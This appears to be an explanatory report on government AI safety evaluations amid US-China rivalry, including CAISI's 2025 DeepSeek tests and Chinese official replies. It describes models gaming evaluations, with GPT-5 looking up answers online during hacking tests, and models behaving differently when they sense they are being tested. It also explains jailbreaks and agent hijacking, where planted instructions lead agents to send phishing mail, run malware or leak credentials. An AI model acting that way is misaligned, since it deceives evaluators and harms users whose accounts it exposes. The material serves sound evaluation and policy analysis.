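# AI Safety Evaluations in US-China Technology Competition: The Accusation of Bias and the Evidence

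## What AI safety evaluations are and how they entered US-China rivalry

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of the potentially harmful things an AI model can do, will agree to do, or does unprompted. Governments, AI companies, security firms and universities run such tests. Since 2025, several of these organizations have compared Chinese models with American ones and reported that the Chinese models perform worse, are easier to misuse, or both. Chinese officials and state media reply that such Western warnings serve to discredit a rival industry and justify sanctions and export controls (government limits on selling or sending goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced chips and, more recently, AI models). American officials describe the tests as a matter of national security. Much of the disagreement is about how the tests work, because the same model can score very differently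 under different conditions.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

Evaluators start from a harm, such as a cyber-attack or the making of a chemical weapon, and write tasks that stand in for it. They then decide how to word the instructions, which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. They run the tasks, score the answers and compare the result with a baseline, often another model's result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

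Any of these choices can change a score. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described the first joint guidance from a network of government testing bodies in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance treats comparability as a problem both in the settings under which a model generates its answers and in the criteria evaluators use to score them.

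A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous. Testers usually remove refusals and filters first, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. They also try to get the model's best performance, since a careless tester will underrate a dangerous model. A safeguard test measures whether the model, or the service around it, refuses or blocks harmful requests. These include plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are worded to make a model comply with something it is meant to refuse. For AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, testers also measure agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task.

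A model can look harmless on one kind of test and dangerous on the other. A weak model may comply with every harmful request but give answers too inaccurate to help anyone, while a strong model that refuses nearly all of them may still worry a government, because anyone who got around the refusals would have an expert assistant. A finding that Chinese models trail American ones in cyber skills is therefore mildly reassuring about safety, but a finding that they refuse less often is concerning, and more so as they become more capable.

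DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the American company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre, measures both capability and safeguards. Scale ran about 30 leading models on its 600 questions, whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were right about half the time, and the best of them about 67% of the time. Even when a model identified a question as open to misuse, it usually answered. Whether that is a safeguard failure is a matter of judgement, because Scale deliberately chose ambiguous questions, and a chemist with honest aims would want many of them answered.

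Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Their behaviour in the test may then be unrepresentative, and if they behave more safely than usual, the results will overstate their safety.

### Open-weight models and online services

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (with Qwen) and Moonshot AI (with Kimi) release models this way. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* contrasts these with the proprietary tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, which customers mostly use through the companies' own services. OpenAI has also released open-weight models, so the division does not follow nationality exactly.

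A company that serves a model online can add filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that identifies suspicious users. Downloaded weights do not include these system-level safeguards.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a tester sends two models the same 100 harmful requests and passes any model that gives no more than 10 harmful answers. Model A is open-weight, and its developer also runs it as a filtered online service. Model B is available only as a filtered online service.

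| Condition | Model A (open-weight) | Model B (online only) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's service, filters on | 4 harmful answers: pass | 5 harmful answers: pass |
| Model alone, filters off | 40 harmful answers: fail | 50 harmful answers: fail, but outsiders cannot run this test |
| Model alone, retrained to stop refusing | 95 harmful answers: fail | Outsiders cannot run this test |

Model A passes with the filters on and fails with them off, though its parameters are the same in both tests. Suppose the tester takes the easiest route to each model, downloading A and using B through its website. The published results would be 40 for A and 5 for B, and a newspaper could report that A is eight times less safe, although A refuses more often than B when both are tested under the same conditions.

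The 40-against-5 comparison is a reasonable measure of what a malicious user can get from each product, because that user can run A without filters but not B. It is a poor measure of how carefully each developer trained its model. If a tester reports the numbers without saying which of these they measure, readers may confuse the two.

Openness helps critics of a test as well as testers. Another laboratory can repeat the work on a downloaded copy, which stays the same, whereas a company can change an online service from week to week. Governments can narrow the difference in access through agreements with developers. For example, the US and British institutes jointly tested models before their release, according to the news list of NIST, the US standards agency. Even allies have not settled what to test. AISI noted that Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems rather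 than models, using test environments that resemble real use.

### The government institutes

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. Britain's is UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In China, state-backed institutions such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the Shanghai AI Laboratory run tests and publish results.

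The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the world's first with public backing according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* focused its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. The announcement named no rival country, and Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Ten days later the government told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But British testing has ties to American industry. The February announcement included a partnership between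 the government and Anthropic, whose chief executive said the company would keep working closely with the institute on evaluations.

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the same month as its British counterpart. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a mandate that joins risk to rivalry. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI is to run unclassified evaluations of national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess:

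- the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including possible backdoors.

Under its mandate, CAISI is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. It is also to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) read the change of name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports his reading on competitiveness, but it also requires CAISI to test American systems for dangerous capabilities. Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship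 and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was referring to earlier American AI policy, but Chinese officials make the same kind of charge against Washington.

A body with these duties has a stake in how American models compare with Chinese ones, which is a good reason to check its results but does not show that they are wrong.

By mid-October 2026, CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that an order of 29 September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The tests of Chinese models that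 matter most to the dispute carry the name CAISI.

The centre is small and its position unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. One director lost the post within days of his appointment in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a separate report, from the news site The Information, of a plan to move three senior officials there. Some critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings in deference to American technology companies; others expect the centre to gain prominence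 and perhaps money. If the critics are right, muted findings about American models would indirectly make Chinese models look worse by comparison.

### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- November 2023: Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and China attended.
- November 2024: Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco, with no Chinese member.
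- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to leading American models on reasoning tasks.
- February and June 2025: Britain and then the United States took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names.
- July 2025: President Trump's AI Action Plan called for federal testing of Chinese models, and CAISI's test of DeepSeek, which CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* links to the plan, followed that autumn.
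- December 2025: The network dropped "safety" as well and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced.
- April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", in a dispute over distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).
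- July 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington could sanction Chinese companies over distillation.
- September 2026: After talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, and Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

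China was still outside the network in July 2026, when AISI listed the same ten members as at the launch.

### Four questions for the evidence

The accusation of bias combines four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

An evaluation result is correct if another competent team, using the same model and method, would get much the same number. The tester's motives have no bearing on this, so a hostile government may measure more accurately than a neutral university. Published methods and open weights help outsiders check a result by repeating the test.

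In the invented example every figure is accurate, but comparing 40 with 5 still misleads anyone who takes it as a judgment of the developers. The fairness of a comparison depends on whether the tester gave each model the same tasks, attempts and safeguards, or had a stated reason not to. It also depends on the choice of models, because a tester can compare one country's newest system with another's old one.

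Even accurate and fair results can mislead if an institute publishes its findings about foreign models but withholds those about domestic ones. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report on 10 June 2026 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. NIST nevertheless lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released six days after that report. One case is far from enough to establish a pattern, and evaluators sometimes have legitimate reasons not to publish. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but accepts that testers should withhold sensitive material on weapons and on ways around safeguards. That is a better reason to withhold details of method than to withhold a whole report.

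Whether officials used a test result as a pretext can be judged from what they had already decided, which tests they cited, and whether a different result would have changed their decisions. The chip controls of October 2022 came almost three years before CAISI tested DeepSeek, so that test cannot have been their original justification, although officials could have used it to defend or extend later measures. In its 20 November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The warning may be sound, but a legislator who accepts it has grounds for restrictions that no clean test result would remove. The same question applies to Chinese officials, who can complain of bias to avoid responding to an accurate finding.

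## What Chinese officials and media say about Western safety reports

Chinese officials have repeatedly accused the United States of seeking pretexts to hold back Chinese AI companies. They were mostly responding to charges of intellectual property theft, threats of sanctions and, in October 2026, a ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies. No official is known to have disputed the method or figures of a CAISI test. The editors of a Chinese magazine came closest to rejecting Western safety evidence, in their introduction to an American think tank's report.

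### Early statements

On 10 February 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the worldwide discussion of the model. He replied that China opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025), an article in Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party. He could not have been responding to CAISI's report on DeepSeek, which came out seven months later.

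When Michael Kratsios of the White House made his "industrial scale" accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. China's Foreign Ministry rejected it as baseless (Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

### Replies to the distillation charges

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's model Fable to build Kimi K3. Sing Tao Headline's *Kimi K3｜白宫：月之暗面窃取美国AI模型 中方：停止诋毁抹黑* (2026) reported two Chinese replies the next day. The Chinese embassy called his words entirely unfounded and told Washington to respect the facts and stop smearing China's achievements. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China opposed turning technology and trade into political tools. The Hong Kong outlet also noted that Kratsios had published no technical evidence.

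The Commerce Ministry followed on 27 July, after a reporter asked about American plans to investigate and perhaps sanction Chinese AI companies. In a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson objected to "baseless excuses to smear Chinese enterprises" and called the American position "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". English-language reports shortened the wording. China Daily's *China calls on US to stop threatening sanctions against AI firms* (2026) used "AI hegemony", and Arain (2026), writing for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, took "smearing" and "typical form of AI hegemony" from the state news agency Xinhua.

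The ministry also said that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the leading American ones and that some already led the world, implying that copying could not explain them. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. These claims do not settle whether Moonshot distilled Fable. A short interval between releases limits the time for copying but does not rule it out. The ministry offered no training records, and Kratsios had offered no technical evidence.

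CSET's introduction notes that the ministry both rejected the charge and defended distillation as a widespread practice. These positions are consistent, but only the denial would clear Moonshot, because Kratsios had said he supported lawful distillation and objected to covert copying of proprietary models.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies thought the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Three Chinese spokespeople replied on 9 September.

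Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry responded to the US advisory on distillation by asking the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations", though she said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Most of her answer was a call for cooperation. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI governance within weeks, which may explain her restraint. The embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, was blunter. He told a Russian state outlet that American talk of distillation was a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Sputnik's *China Rejects US Accusations Regarding AI, Calls It Deliberate Attack* (2026).

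The fullest reply came from China's Commerce Ministry. The newsletter Sinocism published it in Chinese and English as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of "pursuing an industry monopoly under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". The spokesperson also said Washington was tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" by issuing the advisory through security agencies. The ministry suspected the real purpose was to endorse unfair terms in American companies' user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" in the planned dialogue between the two governments. The official English account, Xinhua's *China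 firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), and the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) differ from Sinocism's version only in wording.

The ministry's most specific charge in its reply is that of a double standard. It said American companies disclose in their own research reports that they distil Chinese models extensively. But the American agencies were complaining about access that breached terms of use, while Chinese developers, by the ministry's own account, offer their open-source models to companies everywhere. The ministry responds that the terms themselves are abusive, but that argument is about competition and has no bearing on how safe any model is.

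### The ban on DeepSeek in October 2026

On 19 October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek's products. Mao Ning answered the next day that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026).

The Commerce Ministry used the same expression on the same day and went further. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *美国以窃取商业秘密为由制裁五实体 中国商务部促停止打压* quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that Washington was suppressing and containing Chinese companies in the name of national security. The spokesperson also said the companies had "consistently been committed to providing safe and reliable services" and obeyed the laws of host countries, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That article describes the order as covering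 Chinese companies' AI in general, while Lianhe Zaobao and Xinhua's report on Mao name only DeepSeek.

Of the official replies, this one comes closest to answering a safety concern. But in these accounts, the ministry did not cite any test, Chinese or foreign, to support the claim "safe and reliable", or point to any error in the American case against DeepSeek.

The ministry separately complained that day about sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American court convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the ministry demanded Washington stop "smearing" Chinese companies in connection with those sanctions, so the word's appearance in that week's coverage is not evidence that the ministry was responding to a safety finding.

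### "Threat narratives" and Dario Amodei's essay

In mid-September 2026 a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. His reply was milder than the Commerce Ministry's language, since he described a consequence of the warnings and did not accuse anyone of inventing them.

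The exchange followed an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants democracies to stay ahead of China in AI and supports limits on chip exports. According to Mint, Global Times called his proposal to contain China's AI development an "unrealistic delusion". The newspaper was criticizing the policy of keeping China behind, and someone could think that policy hopeless while sharing all of Amodei's fears about advanced AI.

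Mint's article opens by saying that China dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". It does not attribute the word to any official, so there is no good reason to treat it as a government quotation.

### State media and commentators

State media have described the alleged pretext in more detail than the ministries have. *正听* (2026), a commentary in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, responded to Kratsios in late July. It argued that American officials routinely stir up a story about stolen intellectual property, present themselves as the victims and then impose sanctions.

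The commentary's main evidence that Moonshot had not succeeded by copying was a set of Western rankings. It cited the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who had written that Kimi K3 ranked second in the world on the Vals AI index, third on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index and first on a test of front-end coding. The newspaper accepted these results without question, so it evidently does not object in principle to Western measurement of Chinese models. However, the rankings measure ability and do not cover safeguards.

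On 9 September Global Times complained that the American advisory contained no evidence. AP found the advisory more detailed than earlier accusations. For example, it claimed that Chinese companies bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, though describing a method does not prove that a particular company used it. Global Times also quoted Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He accused Washington of linking companies to the Chinese military by mere assertion, which the newspaper called an apparent attempt to "manufacture justification for further sanctions".

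The same article discusses safety testing directly, which is rare in the Chinese replies. Unnamed experts warned that government restrictions on exchanges over models and safety tests would also damage "AI safety evaluation itself". They cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI before release, which raised fears inside the British government that companies were going along with American protectionism. The experts thus treated a Western government's tests as worth protecting. Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI strategy institute, added that many gaps in AI safety remained and that countries should manage risks "through cooperation rather than exclusion".

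Of the commentators, the editors of the magazine *Wenhua Zongheng* come closest to rejecting safety evidence. They translated *Red Lines*, a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The business site Huxiu republished the translation on 2 September as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). In their introduction, the editors wrote that the report's "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state for the familiar purpose of suppressing China. In their view, American hawks are alarmed because the spread of Chinese AI, 5G networks and solar power threatens their country's monopoly over the world's infrastructure. The editors warned readers that the text "does not represent objective fact".

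The editors nevertheless printed the report's test results. According to one result, DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cybersecurity requests less than half as often as two American models of comparable ability. The Chinese text describes these as requests that "the US side" considers harmful. According to another result, R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test on which human participants averaged 22.6%. The introduction gives readers a reason to suspect the motives behind the report, but it identifies no mistake in either figure and gives no reason to expect different scores if the tests were repeated.

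### Replies to the tests themselves

CAISI gave Chinese officials several occasions to object. Its first report on DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025, found that the company's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The report also used the label "adversary AI", which SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted. In 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

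Kimi K3 is the clearest case of Chinese officials not mentioning a Western test. On 23 July 2026 the American and British institutes published a joint test of the model's hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four days later the Commerce Ministry issued its long statement defending Chinese AI companies from charges about the model. The ministry did not mention the test in that statement, or any test in its statement of 9 September.

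No official criticism of the method of any of these tests has been found, in Chinese or in English. Officials may have replied somewhere less prominent, particularly to the report on DeepSeek V4. It is also unclear whether any official has responded to the count of developers' published safety tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in October 2026.

The Chinese government's silence is weak evidence that it agrees with CAISI's findings. The 2025 report came out the day before China's National Day holiday, and a government may avoid denying a finding so as not to publicise it. Some findings were also flattering, such as CAISI's description of DeepSeek V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. In July the ministry said that some Chinese models have "world-leading capabilities", but it did not present this as a correction of CAISI. The statement seems to conflict with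 the eight-month lag CAISI reported, though a model can lead in one skill while trailing overall.

A former State Department official's account in Just Security gives some reason to doubt that there was a ready-made campaign to discredit Chinese AI. The official wrote that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. Officials who wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had reason to publish at once. However, the same article argues for faster American testing of Chinese models, and its title lists testing, standards and restriction in that order, so at least one American with government experience does see tests as a step towards limits on Chinese AI.

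### Five separate claims

The statements contain several different accusations, and most of them have little to do with tests.

| Claim | Chinese officials | State media and commentators |
|---|---|---|
| The results are false | None about a test; the ministries called the distillation charges groundless | *Wenhua Zongheng*'s editors, about the CNAS report as a whole |
| The comparisons are unfair | No known statement | No known statement |
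| The standards are double | Commerce Ministry, 27 July and 9 September 2026, about distillation | Liu Wei in Global Times, about distillation |
| Warnings protect commercial interests | Commerce Ministry, 9 September 2026, about the joint advisory | Liu Wei in Global Times, about the joint advisory |
| The stated concern is a pretext for suppression | Commerce Ministry, about intellectual property theft (27 July 2026), distillation (9 September) and national security (20 October); Mao Ning, more mildly, about national security (20 October) | Science and Technology Daily, about intellectual property theft; Liu Wei and *Wenhua Zongheng*'s editors, about national security |

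Chinese officials call Western safety reports a pretext, a claim that repeating the tests could not refute. They have not claimed that the test results are false or the comparisons unfair, although Chinese institutions could check either by repeating the tests.

The official wording is also largely formulaic. Lin Jian in July and the Commerce Ministry in July, September and October used the same Chinese terms to accuse Washington of "politicizing" and "instrumentalizing" technology and trade. In October, Mao Ning introduced her objection as one China "consistently" holds. These phrases fit a distillation charge, a trade secrets case and a procurement ban equally well, so they are poor evidence that officials have studied any particular safety report.

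In these statements, Chinese officials do not accuse the United States of selective publication, though they could have cited CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, which came after the reported order to stop publishing. That accusation would have been harder to make against Britain, because its institute's published tests covered only American systems until 2026, according to Just Security.

### Chen Yixin's warnings about American models

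In mid-September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risks in the magazine of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen listed six major risks and put the threat to China's political system first. Chen wrote that "hostile forces" could use generative AI to fabricate political rumours cheaply and in bulk.

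Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organizations could now find vulnerabilities quickly and in large numbers, "posing serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure". He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin points out that he did not discuss China's own hacking operations. Chen also worried that foreign intelligence agencies would use AI for "large-scale espionage", according to Mint.

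American warnings about Chinese models often resemble Chen's. A security official names a rival country's product and infers a danger from what it can do, without citing a case of harm. If Chen's warning is reasonable prudence, an American test of Kimi K3's hacking skills is also reasonable in principle, and if such warnings stretch the concept of national security too far, so does his. Both models he warns about are closed American systems, so his assessment presumably relies heavily on what American companies and Western testers have published about them.

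Chen announced no sanction or ban, whereas American warnings have come with both. A defender of the Chinese position could point to this difference, but it is limited because China already requires public AI services to pass a government security review and register before launch.

Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports both his alarm and Beijing's dismissal of American calls to slow AI development. These positions are consistent, because a government can think a technology dangerous and also think that a rival exploits the danger for its own ends. Chen described AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). His article strongly suggests that Beijing does not regard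 warnings about AI as mere invention.

### Similar accusations outside China

American officials have made comparable charges at home. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favour. The Commerce Ministry's complaint of 9 September that security agencies were serving the interests of certain companies reflects a similar suspicion about who benefits from warnings. Sacks wanted to spare American companies from regulation, while the ministry wanted to spare Chinese companies from sanctions. Proof of a commercial motive would not show that a warning was wrong in either case.

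It is unclear whether any government other than China's has adopted the accusation. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency that carried Liu Chang's reply, had published an article in July 2026 in which experts attributed a reported American campaign against Chinese AI to anxiety over fading technological supremacy. State media repeating the argument does not amount to a statement by the Russian government.

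## The US government's 2025 test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, described it as the US government's first comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek's models. CAISI measured very large differences in resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking, and much smaller differences in how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. It based its cost finding on a comparison with only one American model. The Commerce Department presented all these findings as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which goes well beyond what CAISI measured.

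### Models, benchmarks and hosting

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), an updated version called R1-0528 (May) and V3.1 (August). The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, all from August 2025, and Anthropic's Opus 4 from May. Of the American models, only gpt-oss was open-weight. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that DeepSeek released V3.2 in the week CAISI published its results, which therefore did not cover the company's newest model at the time.

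The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some were public, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Others were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and federal agencies.

*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own machines. CAISI could do this only for DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss. The security results therefore apply to DeepSeek's downloaded weights, and DeepSeek's own app may behave differently. CAISI later gave the same warning in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also covered DeepSeek V4, writing that the Chinese companies' online services might produce different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

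NIST did not say in its press release whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's filters were on during the 2025 security tests. If they were, part of the measured difference came from the filters rather than from how each developer trained its model.

### Performance

The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reprinted scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks. They are percentages of tasks solved:

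| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
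| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

The highest American score beats V3.1's on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 33.5 on Cybench. The best American model is GPT-5 on five benchmarks and Opus 4 on three, and V3.1 beats Opus 4 on science and on both mathematics tests. Taking the highest score from two American companies' models gives the American side a small advantage over a single Chinese company.

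The phrase "over 20% more tasks" could mean a difference in percentage points or a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 11.9 percentage points higher than V3.1, a relative difference of 22%. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher, a relative difference of 84%.

Cheating by the models could have inflated some scores. CAISI searched the records of its hacking tests for cases where models had looked up answers online, and found three for GPT-5 on Cybench and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three came from a single run through the 40 exercises, discounting them would lower GPT-5's score by only 7.5 points and leave it far ahead of V3.1. CAISI deserves credit for publishing an audit that reflected slightly badly on an American model.

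### Cost

NIST's cost finding concerns only one U.S. model, although its heading states that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. On average, it cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model to reach similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks, which means the DeepSeek model cost about 54% more.

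Developers usually advertise a price per token (a fragment of a word), but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. Which model is cheaper can therefore depend on the task. In its 2026 evaluation of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, CAISI listed that model's price as $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, compared with $0.75 and $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. If both models used the same number of tokens, a task with 100,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output would cost about 21 cents on V4 Pro and 12 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. A task with 10,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost about 37 cents on V4 Pro and 46 cents on GPT-5.4 mini.

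The 2025 finding thus holds for a buyer who wants the cheapest model of roughly V3.1's ability through an online service. It does not mean that American models in general were cheaper, and a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers has different costs.

### Agent hijacking

Testers give an agent ordinary work, such as handling email, in a simulated setting and count how often it obeys the planted instructions. CAISI had earlier developed this method on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a public framework from ETH Zurich, so it did not design the method to catch Chinese models.

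Agents running on R1-0528, which CAISI rated DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or handed over the user's login details.

NIST's press release does not give the rates behind this ratio, and the danger is hard to judge without them. If American agents obeyed 1% of the time, R1-0528 obeyed 12% of the time, but if they obeyed 8% of the time, it obeyed 96% of the time and would be almost unusable as an agent. The American average cannot have been much above 8%, because R1-0528's rate would then exceed 100%.

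The press did report one absolute rate. V3.1 sent the phishing email in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. There is no meaningful ratio between 48% and zero. If the American model had failed once in 100 attempts, the headline could have been "48 times", and if it had failed once in 1,000, "480 times", with almost no difference in risk to users of either model. The 48% rate is more useful than a ratio, and it is alarming on its own.

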